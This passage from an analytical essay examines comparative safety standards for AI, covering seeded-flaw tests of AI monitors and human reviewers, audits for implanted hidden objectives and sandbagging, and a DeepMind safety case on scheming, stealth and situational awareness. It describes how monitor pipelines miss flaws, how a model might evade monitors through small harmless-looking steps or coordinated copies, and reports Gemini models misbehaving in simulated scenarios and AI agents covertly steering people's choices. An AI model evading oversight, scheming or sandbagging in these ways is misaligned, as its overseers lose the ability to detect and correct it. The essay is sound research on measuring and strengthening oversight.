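After ten steps it is 4.9%, and after 20 it is 8%, even though every comparison was accurate. If the regulator compared all 20 devices with the original, none could exceed 3.15%. Many real products improve, but the procedure would not detect a cumulative decline when they don't.

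AI developers release new versions far more often than hip manufacturers do, and it is natural to compare each version with the last. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a similar comparison. Developers need not bring in outside evaluators for a model that is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. To guard against a long chain of comparisons, the code requires the reference model to have been through a full risk assessment. However, it also accepts models that were on the market before the code was published, much as American law accepted the hips of the 1960s.

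### When the comparator is a rival

The leading AI companies have also begun to tie their own duties to their competitors' conduct. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company's models need once they reach certain dangerous capabilities. It lets OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer releases a model with such capabilities but without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

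The reason for the exception is marginal risk, the risk that one more system adds to what is already there. If anyone can get instructions for a biological weapon from a rival's unguarded model, refusing to give them out may protect nobody. This argument is reasonable when one system can substitute for another in causing the same harm, but not when each system is a separate source of danger. Suppose a rival's AI has a 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. Adding a second AI with an independent 1% chance almost doubles the total risk, to 1.99%, even though the rival was already taking the same risk.

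Marginal risks also add up, even if every company can call its own contribution small. OpenAI's last condition, to stay more protective than the rival, was meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But OpenAI could meet it by being only slightly safer than a very unsafe competitor, so most of the protection has to come from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI would assess itself.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. City AM reported in *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* that, after the revision, such pauses would not apply if Anthropic believed it was not ahead of its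 competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one careful company stopped while the others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

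The policy now has two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, the industry-wide column includes security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers, and a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, records of all important development work, and published risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide standards alone, but it has made some further commitments that apply if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting those standards.

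Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside the company, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He describes the revision as abandoning many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its promises. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, readers disputed what such commitments had meant. One found it odd to read a promise to delay as if it had ended with "unless other groups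 are not also delaying".

The soundness of Anthropic's new argument doesn't depend on whether the company kept its word. The argument compares real alternatives, as Demsetz advised, and a pause that achieved nothing would be a poor choice. Suppose the other developers together create a 10% risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic would add an independent 2% by continuing. Continuing then makes the world safer only if Anthropic's research and example reduce the others' risk to below about 8.2%. They might, but Anthropic's presence could also make the others hurry, and a company that earns money by continuing is badly placed to judge.

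At best, the argument shows only that continuing is better than stopping alone, given what everyone else is doing. The total risk in the example is still about 10%, which no regulator of power stations or aircraft would consider. Anthropic does not claim otherwise, since it publishes the stricter column and says the best way to put it into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. But a company's rivals can use the same argument. If each waits for the others, all of them can act reasonably by this standard while the risk stays the same.

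### Tests for a justified comparator

A comparison should involve the same task and stakes. Under the British draft, human data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are unimpaired and attentive. Waymo's published rates meet the condition on places and circumstances for ordinary city streets, but they don't cover motorways or snow, which is rare in its cities. Applying the human error rate in software review to research on whether an AI might seize power changes both the task and the stakes.

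Someone must also have measured how safe the comparator is. The phrase "careful and competent" had been in the law for decades without anyone knowing how often careful and competent drivers crash. A regulator can still use the phrase to judge conduct, as courts do, but cannot claim to have shown that a machine is equally safe until it has crash rates for both.

Equal totals may consist of very different failures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the rates, and notes that a type makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes if its rate falls by more than the total. In Waymo's data, rear-end crashes are about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes and about half of Waymo's. This is not alarming in itself, because their rate also fell by 48%, and IIHS found that Waymo cars rarely run into the back of others. Failures that don't appear in crash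 statistics are more worrying. In late 2025, school officials in Austin reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and the company recalled its software. No child was hurt, so the injury figures were unaffected. People pass school buses too, but one person's bad habit affects only that person's driving, while every car in a fleet can have the same fault. An AI checker can likewise match people's miss rate and still be more dangerous if every copy misses the same flaws.

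The people at risk should have some say in choosing the comparator. Starr's data suggest that people demand far more safety when they have not chosen the danger, and a pedestrian does not choose to share the road with a robotaxi. In workshops for the British government, participants moderately supported using a careful and competent driver as the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was above average. An overall comparison permits trading passengers' lives against bystanders', but the draft principles would not, because they rule out any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. Nobody has consulted the public in a comparable way about how AI companies should check their most capable systems, although a catastrophe would also harm people who are not their customers.

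Finally, a comparator needs a floor that does not move. One way to provide it is to compare every version with the same fixed reference, as a regulator could have done with hips. Another is to combine the comparison with an absolute limit, so that a system is acceptable only if

**its risk ≤ the comparator's risk, and its risk ≤ T**

where T is again the highest tolerable risk. If T is 0.1% and the comparator's risk is 0.02%, the comparison decides, and developers cannot let standards slip merely because the law would allow it. If a rival releases a system with a 5% chance of catastrophe, the limit decides, and a developer that gets its own risk down to 4% has still exceeded it by a factor of 40.

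## Measuring whether oversight meets the standard

To check oversight against any standard, absolute or comparative, testers have to estimate how much it misses. They can use methods that researchers have used to study human reviewers: planting flaws, waiting for missed flaws to come to light, or comparing what several reviewers found.

### Planting flaws on purpose

A seeded flaw is one that testers plant to measure how often reviewers find it. Suppose a software company wants to know how often its reviewers miss dangerous changes. It can test this with seeded flaws in five steps.

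1. Choose the types of flaw. The testers list the dangers that matter, such as a missing password check or a backdoor (a hidden way into the system), and decide how many of each to plant.
2. Plant them in real work. Each flaw goes into an ordinary change among hundreds of others, and the testers keep a secret list.
3. Run the whole review process, with the usual people, tools and deadlines.
4. Count the flaws that pass, separately for each type.
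5. Remove every seeded flaw before it can do any harm.

If testers plant 50 flaws and reviewers find 40 of them, the detection rate is 80%. Testers can also use this rate to estimate how many real flaws remain, an idea that Harlan Mills of IBM proposed for software in the early 1970s. Suppose the reviewers also found 24 real flaws in the same work. If they find real flaws as often as planted ones, the work contained about 30 real flaws (24 ÷ 0.8), so about six remain.

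### Guns on the X-ray screen

American airports test their screeners this way. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a system called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener should spot it and call for a search. Managers check the scores every month, and anyone who scores below a secret target has to retrain.

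The system was better at training individuals than at measuring the whole service. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. Some new X-ray machines could not run the software, and older ones could not send results automatically. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had not analysed the national figures for trends in performance, and GAO found the figures too incomplete to describe any. The TSA also replaced images that screeners found too easy and reconsidered those that many missed, so the average score could change even if the screeners' skill did not. GAO later recorded that the TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

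Projected images test only the person at the X-ray machine. To test the rest of the checkpoint, the TSA had local staff send role players through with knives, guns and simulated bombs about 6,500 times a year. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Officials suspected screeners had been recognising the local role players. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, staff said it was hard to find people the screeners did not know, and one small airport relied on new recruits, the National Guard and the FBI. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with local managers.

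### Samples with known answers

American medical laboratories take a comparable test to keep their certificates. An approved programme sends them samples whose contents have been established in advance, and they report what they find. The federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the usual staff to test these samples alongside patients' samples, using the same methods and testing them the same number of times. Laboratories may not discuss their results with each other before the reporting deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends a test sample elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate for at least a year.

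An earlier version of *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the pass mark in bacteriology at 80%. A laboratory that fails two tests in a row, or two out of three, has not participated successfully and may face sanctions, although the regulator can order training instead the first time.

eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires bacteriology programmes to send laboratories at least five samples on each of at least three occasions a year. With so few samples, a laboratory that gets one in five wrong still has a 74% chance of scoring at least four out of five on any one occasion. Even a perfect score on all 15 samples in a year is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%, so the test can identify some bad laboratories but cannot show that one is very good.

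Staff also usually know which samples are tests, because most programmes send clearly identified samples on a schedule announced in advance, as Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) note in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*. A laboratory may break the rules by taking extra care with these samples, and its score then reflects its best work rather than its typical work.

### Who checks the work of AI agents

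In November 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, proposed using seeded flaws to test oversight inside AI companies. Its report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), describes how these companies are passing research, the review of that research and, increasingly, decisions about it to AI agents. AI monitors read most of the agents' work and refer suspicious cases to people. The report suggests planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, across all the agents' activity and measuring the share that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers catch.

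Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches a human safety reviewer. They infer from OpenAI's own reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work records went to people for review. For Anthropic, they had to combine several published figures.

- The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week.
- That is one or two in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.
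- People review about 50 of them.
- The share that people review is therefore between 0.00005% and 0.0001%, or at most one in a million.

This is a rough estimate because Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts. It covers only the company's most-used internal platform. It counts dedicated safety reviews, so it doesn't measure how often engineers read their agents' code during ordinary work.

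Reviewing a tiny share of cases can be enough, and 50 reviews a week could suffice if the monitors reliably picked out the 50 worst cases. Apollo has tested how well some monitors do this by planting failures in real transcripts from one Anthropic product and one OpenAI product. But Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not evaluated its human review step extensively, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had already pointed out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

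Testing only the monitors can make oversight look much better than it is. Suppose testers plant 1,000 flaws in a company's agent activity. The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | Flaws lost here | Flaws left to catch |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor does not cover this part of the work | 50 | 950 |
| The monitor reads the work but raises no alarm | 95 | 855 |
| An automatic filter discards the alarm | 342 | 513 |
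| A human reviewer dismisses it | 103 | 410 |

Testing the monitor only on the work it covers would give a detection rate of 90%, but the whole process catches 41%. Most of the misses come from the filter, which a test of only the monitor or only the human reviewers would not cover. At Anthropic, automatic filtering and AI summaries reduce 100,000 alarms to about 50, so the filter deserves at least as much testing as the human reviewers.

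Seeded flaws also take up reviewers' time. If reviewers see 50 cases a week and the company allows five of those to be tests, testing them on 150 seeded flaws will take 30 weeks. By then the agents, and probably the monitors, will have changed.

Finding a flaw is not much use if the response comes too late, so Pistillo and colleagues would also measure response time. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agents' run. Delays could be far longer in an emergency. At 50 cases a week, reviewers would need almost two years to get through 5,000 alarms, though they could presumably work faster if they had to.

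The report suggests a similar test for important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Testers would give managers some deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many the managers reject. In one trial the report cites, each person's AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. To know how much the agents influenced these choices, we would need to know how often people pick the same options without such advice.

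### How many flaws to plant

If oversight misses a share *m* of flaws, its chance of catching all of *n* seeded flaws is (1 − m)ⁿ, provided that the misses are independent. A perfect score therefore becomes less and less likely as *m* rises. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no misses in 30 trials, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. By the same formula, showing a miss rate below 2% takes about 150 seeded flaws with no misses.

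Good oversight can easily fail such a test. A process that misses 1% of flaws, half the rate the 2% standard allows, has only a 22% chance of catching all 150. Testers can allow a few misses if they plant more flaws.

| Misses allowed | Seeded flaws needed to show a miss rate below 2% | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 22% |
| 2 | 315 | 39% |
| 5 | 525 | 57% |
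| 12 | 970 | 82% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they begin with 150 flaws, see one miss and keep adding flaws until the result looks acceptable, they no longer have 95% confidence in it.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same rule to automated cars in 2016. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, because detecting a small difference between two low death rates takes far more data.

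Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost the distance required in the first calculation. But they include at least one death, in a San Francisco crash in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The national death rate includes deaths regardless of who is at fault, so this one counts and raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match people on that measure, so Waymo could compare injury rates years before it could compare death rates. Similarly, an AI company can soon measure how well it catches common, minor flaws, but it learns less from this about how well it catches rare, catastrophic ones.

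### Showing that a new process is no worse

A comparative standard requires measuring both the AI and the people it is compared with. Finding no statistically significant difference between them isn't enough, because a small enough test will rarely show one even when a real difference exists. If people miss three of ten flaws and an AI misses five, the difference could easily be chance, but the result doesn't show that the AI is as good.

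Medical researchers deal with this by running non-inferiority trials. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest deterioration they will accept. The new treatment passes only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes a deterioration as large as the margin.

Suppose that people miss 30 of 100 seeded flaws and a new process misses 25 of another 100. The new process has a miss rate five percentage points lower, and the 95% interval for the difference is

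**−5 ± 1.96 × √(30 × 70/100 + 25 × 75/100) = −5 ± 12.4**

or from about −17 points to +7. The process could be much better than people or as much as seven points worse. It passes with a ten-point margin and fails with a five-point margin, even though it did better in the test.

Testing with more flaws would narrow the interval. With about 155 in each group and the same miss rates, the process would also pass with the five-point margin. But if the process and people both truly missed 30% of flaws, each group would need about 1,300 to give the process an 80% chance of passing with that margin.

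The test can often be smaller if both processes are given the same flaws. Suppose that of 100 flaws, both miss 20, only people miss another ten, and only the new process misses another five. The totals are still 30 and 25, but the interval now runs from about −12.5 to +2.5, so the new process passes if the allowed margin is five points. Because the flaws are the same, chance differences in their difficulty no longer affect the comparison.

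No calculation can determine the right margin. A margin of ten points here would allow a process that missed 40% of flaws instead of 30%, which is a third more. If a company replaced its process every year and accepted a slightly worse one each time, its oversight could also decline gradually, as medical devices can through a series of comparisons.

The MASAI trial in Sweden, for example, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

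The researchers had no planted tumours to test detection with, so they counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a clear result and before the next screening. Some of these had been visible on the mammogram and others had grown since, but random assignment should have made the newer cancers equally common in both groups.

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in early 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had chosen a margin of 1.20, which allowed an increase of up to a fifth. AI-supported screening narrowly passed because the upper end of the interval was below that margin, but it would have failed with a margin of 1.10.

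Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers detected at screening or diagnosed later, compared with 73.8% without AI, and false alarms were about equally common. This is strong evidence for that particular combination of software and radiologists, but it is little evidence about AI on its own, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### Estimating what several reviewers all missed

Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have borrowed the method to estimate how many flaws a program contains. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, and a second reviewer, working separately, finds 15. Ten flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found ten of the first one's 20, so she seems to find about half of all flaws. If her 15 are half, there are 30 in total:

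**20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

Together the two reviewers have found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. The estimate is uncertain because the numbers are so small, and the reviewers could have got the same results by chance if 11 remained.

The method needs no planted flaws, but it assumes that reviewers find flaws independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the program contains another 20 flaws that neither reviewer can see because they share a blind spot. Their lists would be the same as before, so the method would still estimate that five flaws remain, when the true number is 25.

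The estimate is also too low when some flaws are merely harder to find. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 21 flaws, and 16.5 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 27. Together the reviewers have found 25 or 26, so they would conclude that only one or two were left, when there were 24 or 25.

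In an extreme case, two copies of the same AI model find the same 20 flaws, and the formula gives a total of 20 with none remaining, even if the program contains 200. Conversely, if one reviewer looks only for security flaws and the other only for calculation errors, their lists will barely overlap, and the estimate may be far too high. The method is therefore more useful for justifying further review than for deciding that review is complete.

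### When seeded flaws give the wrong answer

Seeded flaws may not resemble real ones, so tests that use them can mislead. Medical laboratories have had this problem with artificial test samples. In an example from CLN, a magazine for clinical laboratories, one group of laboratories measured about twice as much vitamin D as another in artificial samples, but slightly less than the other group in real patient samples.

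The detection rate for seeded flaws can depend heavily on the mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones. If nine tenths of the seeded flaws are obvious, the overall detection rate is 83%. If only half of the flaws in real work are obvious, the rate there is 55%. Testers can avoid some of this error by publishing a separate rate for each type of flaw, but they still have to guess how common each type is in real work.

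People and AI models also behave differently when they suspect a test. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded-flaw tests to exaggerate how much oversight catches. Frequent testing partly solves this problem for people. The TSA uses projected images partly to keep its screeners alert, and a screener who knows that any bag might contain a fake gun has to look carefully at all of them, so the extra care becomes part of the normal process. This works only if the fakes look real, because a monitor that could tell planted flaws from real ones might score perfectly and still miss real flaws.

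Oversight is hardest to measure for flaws that nobody thought to plant. Catching all 150 planted backdoors is no evidence that it would catch a different kind of danger, and planting 1,500 would not change that. Chan and colleagues propose that when such a flaw comes to light, the company should work out which people and systems reviewed the work, how serious the flaw was and how long it went unnoticed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that this information arrives late. It is therefore useful only for flaws that a company can survive.

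Chan and colleagues also propose instructing an AI to subvert research and checking whether the company's usual oversight catches it. The AI may come up with flaws the testers would not have imagined. But an AI instructed to cause trouble may not act like one with its own reasons to do so. Its ideas are also limited by its abilities at the time of the test.

### Searching for implanted objectives

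In some recent experiments, researchers plant the flaw in the AI system itself. They train a model to have an objective or habit that it does not reveal, then ask other people to find out what it is.

Anthropic published one of the first such experiments in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams that did not know about this objective then investigated the model. Three could study its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

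Three out of four is a 75% success rate, but the 95% interval for such a small sample is about 19% to 99%. The teams were also all looking for the same objective, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would find others. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same kind of model on its own found the objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

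The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test later that year. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Including harmless models was important because, without them, an auditor could get a perfect score by declaring every model suspicious.

Researchers have since built larger collections, such as AuditBench (2026), which contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Success at finding the behaviour varied greatly with how researchers had implanted it. This is the problem of unrepresentative seeds again, since nobody knows which method, if any, produces models like those that might develop a hidden objective by accident.

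Other results from 2026 are mixed. In January, Anthropic researchers reported that an audit like those the company runs before release could catch a model trained to commit fairly open sabotage. In August, the company described another deliberately misaligned model, Hacker-Opus. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the models Anthropic sells. A company therefore could not treat a good result on those tests alone as evidence that its own model differed from Hacker-Opus.

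## A safety case built on comparison with human employees

In 2025 Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of its most capable models, with its own employees to try to show that the model was safe. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and eight colleagues argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming while it was used inside the company, whatever its goals. They did not try to show that it had no inclination to scheme, which would have been harder.

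1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies.
2. AI systems inside the company will face oversight that is at least as strong and works at least as well.
3. To cause severe harm, an AI would therefore need the stealth of the most skilled humans, meaning the ability to act against its developer's wishes without anyone noticing.
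4. It would also need some situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
5. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both abilities.
6. It therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Severe harm would require both abilities, so the model would be safe if it lacked either one. The argument can therefore tolerate some doubt about each. If there is a 20% chance that the model has each ability, and the chances are independent, there is only a 4% chance that it has both. But the chances may not be independent, because a model could fail both sets of tests on purpose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has both abilities and is hiding them. If the chance of each ability is still 20% overall, and the chances are otherwise independent, the chance of both is about 11%.

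### Sixteen tests

Five of the tests were about stealth. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, alter or delete the traces, and avoid detection afterwards. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would not flag it. The other three involved patterns in the oversight, breaking rules as part of a long-term strategy, and influencing a person's decisions.

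The other 11 tests were about situational awareness. In nine of them, the model worked on a computer and could finish its task only if it realised it had to change a configuration file. The last two involved a broken tool and information in the computer's logs.

According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the 11 situational awareness tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical level of capability in any area it tested and was "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm".

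Phuong and her colleagues warned that their tests might be too specific, that few people had taken them for comparison, and that the model might do better with improved tools. They also acknowledged that an AI could act too fast for its overseers, and that, to save money, a company might oversee it less strictly than it would an employee. They published the tests for others to use, and limited their conclusion to the model and its immediate successors over about four months.

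### The external review

Six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Each had spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which together came to roughly four months of full-time work. They had little contact with DeepMind and no access to unpublished evidence. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop the review method they used. The reviewers list 20 reasons to doubt particular steps of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind's researchers had already raised ten of these, but had not said how much risk each one left or why that risk was acceptable.

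The comparison with employees was one of the weakest parts. A diagram in DeepMind's paper includes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that such oversight had worked in the past. They gave two main counterexamples to the claim.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The reviewers cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change passed the company's ordinary controls, although nobody was trying to hide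 anything.

Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion. DeepMind's paper did not define the term, though the company had elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and the CrowdStrike failure might not count as one. DeepMind could defend its premise by setting a higher threshold, but its safety case would then not cover disasters on the scale of CrowdStrike.

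Both examples were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's premise was about sabotage. They still matter because an AI that made the same change deliberately would need to hide only its intent, not the change. But companies make vast numbers of software changes, and we can't estimate from two disasters how likely a saboteur would be to succeed.

The reviewers mention a closer parallel in passing. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing positions that a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden behind fictitious trades. He knew the bank's controls from an earlier job there. An AI that helps write a company's monitoring software could have the same advantage.

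### Why an AI is not like one employee

The second step of DeepMind's argument, that oversight of AI systems will be as effective as oversight of people, has its own problems. Like Bowkis and colleagues, the reviewers worry about the volume of AI output and about errors shared by many copies of a model. They add that AI systems act faster than people, and that many copies, each with limited permissions, might together have access to almost the whole company network.

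An AI may also need less ability than DeepMind assumed. Its instructions and stored notes might already contain the facts about its surroundings that the tests required it to discover. It could carry out a series of steps that each look harmless, so no single step triggers an alarm. An employee might also give it too much access by mistake, and it might then need neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause harm.

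The reviewers were also unsure what "inside the company" meant. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use, so a model used throughout Google could do far more damage than one used only by DeepMind's researchers.

### How much the tests show

For each of DeepMind's claims, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They rated the support as strong, moderate, weak or neutral, or found that the evidence counted against the claim.

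| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect what real scheming would require | Moderate |
| The model does worse on them than people do | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth in real use | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails these tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks the situational awareness that scheming would require in real use | Weak |

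The tests were narrow, so they give weaker support to the claims about real use. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests involve a configuration file and are so similar that the reviewers counted about three distinct tests in total. A model that understood its situation might also fail because it was bad at using the computer. The reviewers found that only two of the stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Two others counted slightly against it, including the one about influencing people, in which models swayed decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

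The tests also examined ability, not willingness. In more recent simulations, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the scenarios was set up to provoke them. If a model is sometimes willing to misbehave, the safety case depends more on whether it is unable to cause severe harm.

### Did the reviewers demand perfection?

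Most of what the reviewers asked for is routine in safety-critical industries. They wanted DeepMind to define the system, list the ways it could cause harm, set a target for risk and estimate how much risk remained. Car makers decide how strict to be by asking how bad a failure would be, how often people would be exposed to it and whether a driver could control it. The reviewers asked the same questions about Gemini and concluded it needed very rigorous safety engineering. That standard still allows some risk, and the reviewers would let a developer accept remaining doubts after assessing and disclosing the risk.

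Some of the reviewers' demands went further. They said that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that tests of a model's behaviour cannot demonstrate this. They gave no unit of time, but if they meant per hour of operation, the figure is about the same as the aviation target. They also complained that DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, which nobody can currently prove about any advanced model. Their request that DeepMind either take some measure against deliberate underperformance or show how much it would affect the conclusion was fairer.

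They also judged the paper as if Google had relied on it to decide whether to use the model, though they admitted they did not know whether it had. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called the company's capability levels for misalignment exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk for them. But Google had included the test results among the safety evaluations in its technical report and used them to support a public conclusion about severe harm, so it was reasonable to ask whether the results were good enough.

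The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's argument did not justify such a strong claim. The claim could still be true, and the reviewers did not say that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and said that its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

### Repairing the comparison

The reviewers recommended limiting the claim to scheming in one clearly described setting. They suggested setting the limit for stealth below the level of the best humans, because an AI may not need to be that stealthy, and requiring evidence that the model falls below this limit. They also wanted DeepMind to test the complete system with its tools and memory, and to show how well its human reviewers and monitors perform against a model trying to evade them.

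To meet the tests for a justified comparator, DeepMind would also have to measure how well its oversight works on people. It could ask trusted employees to try to get harmless imitations of sabotage past the company's normal controls, then have the model attempt the same thing with the same permissions. Suppose employees succeed in 5 of 50 attempts and the model in 1 of 50. If the model does 20 times as much work as an employee and makes 20 times as many attempts, it will still succeed four times as often, unless the company withdraws it after catching it once. The comparison should therefore cover the total harm expected from each over a year, not one attempt by each.

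The experiment would have to include attempts spread over many small steps and attempts by several copies of the model working together, since these are among the ways an AI differs from an employee. DeepMind would also need a fixed limit on risk, because an AI no more dangerous than a human employee could still cause a loss as large as the €4.9 billion Kerviel lost his employer.

The comparison would soon need repeating, because developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that a model lacks according to the safety case, such as situational awareness, which makes a model a better assistant. DeepMind's four months had passed well before the review appeared. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained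 that Google reported gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its tests of misalignment and AI research without giving details. Google said the model was too inconsistent to reach the relevant level. The April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a separate capability level for stealth and situational awareness.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has tried to show that its models pose little risk without relying mainly on a comparison with people. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in 2025, it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work or escape its control. The report was practice for those Anthropic expected to owe under its safety policy. Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe, such as putting a backdoor in code or corrupting the training data of future models.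 It argued that the risk was very low because the models were unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing them, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

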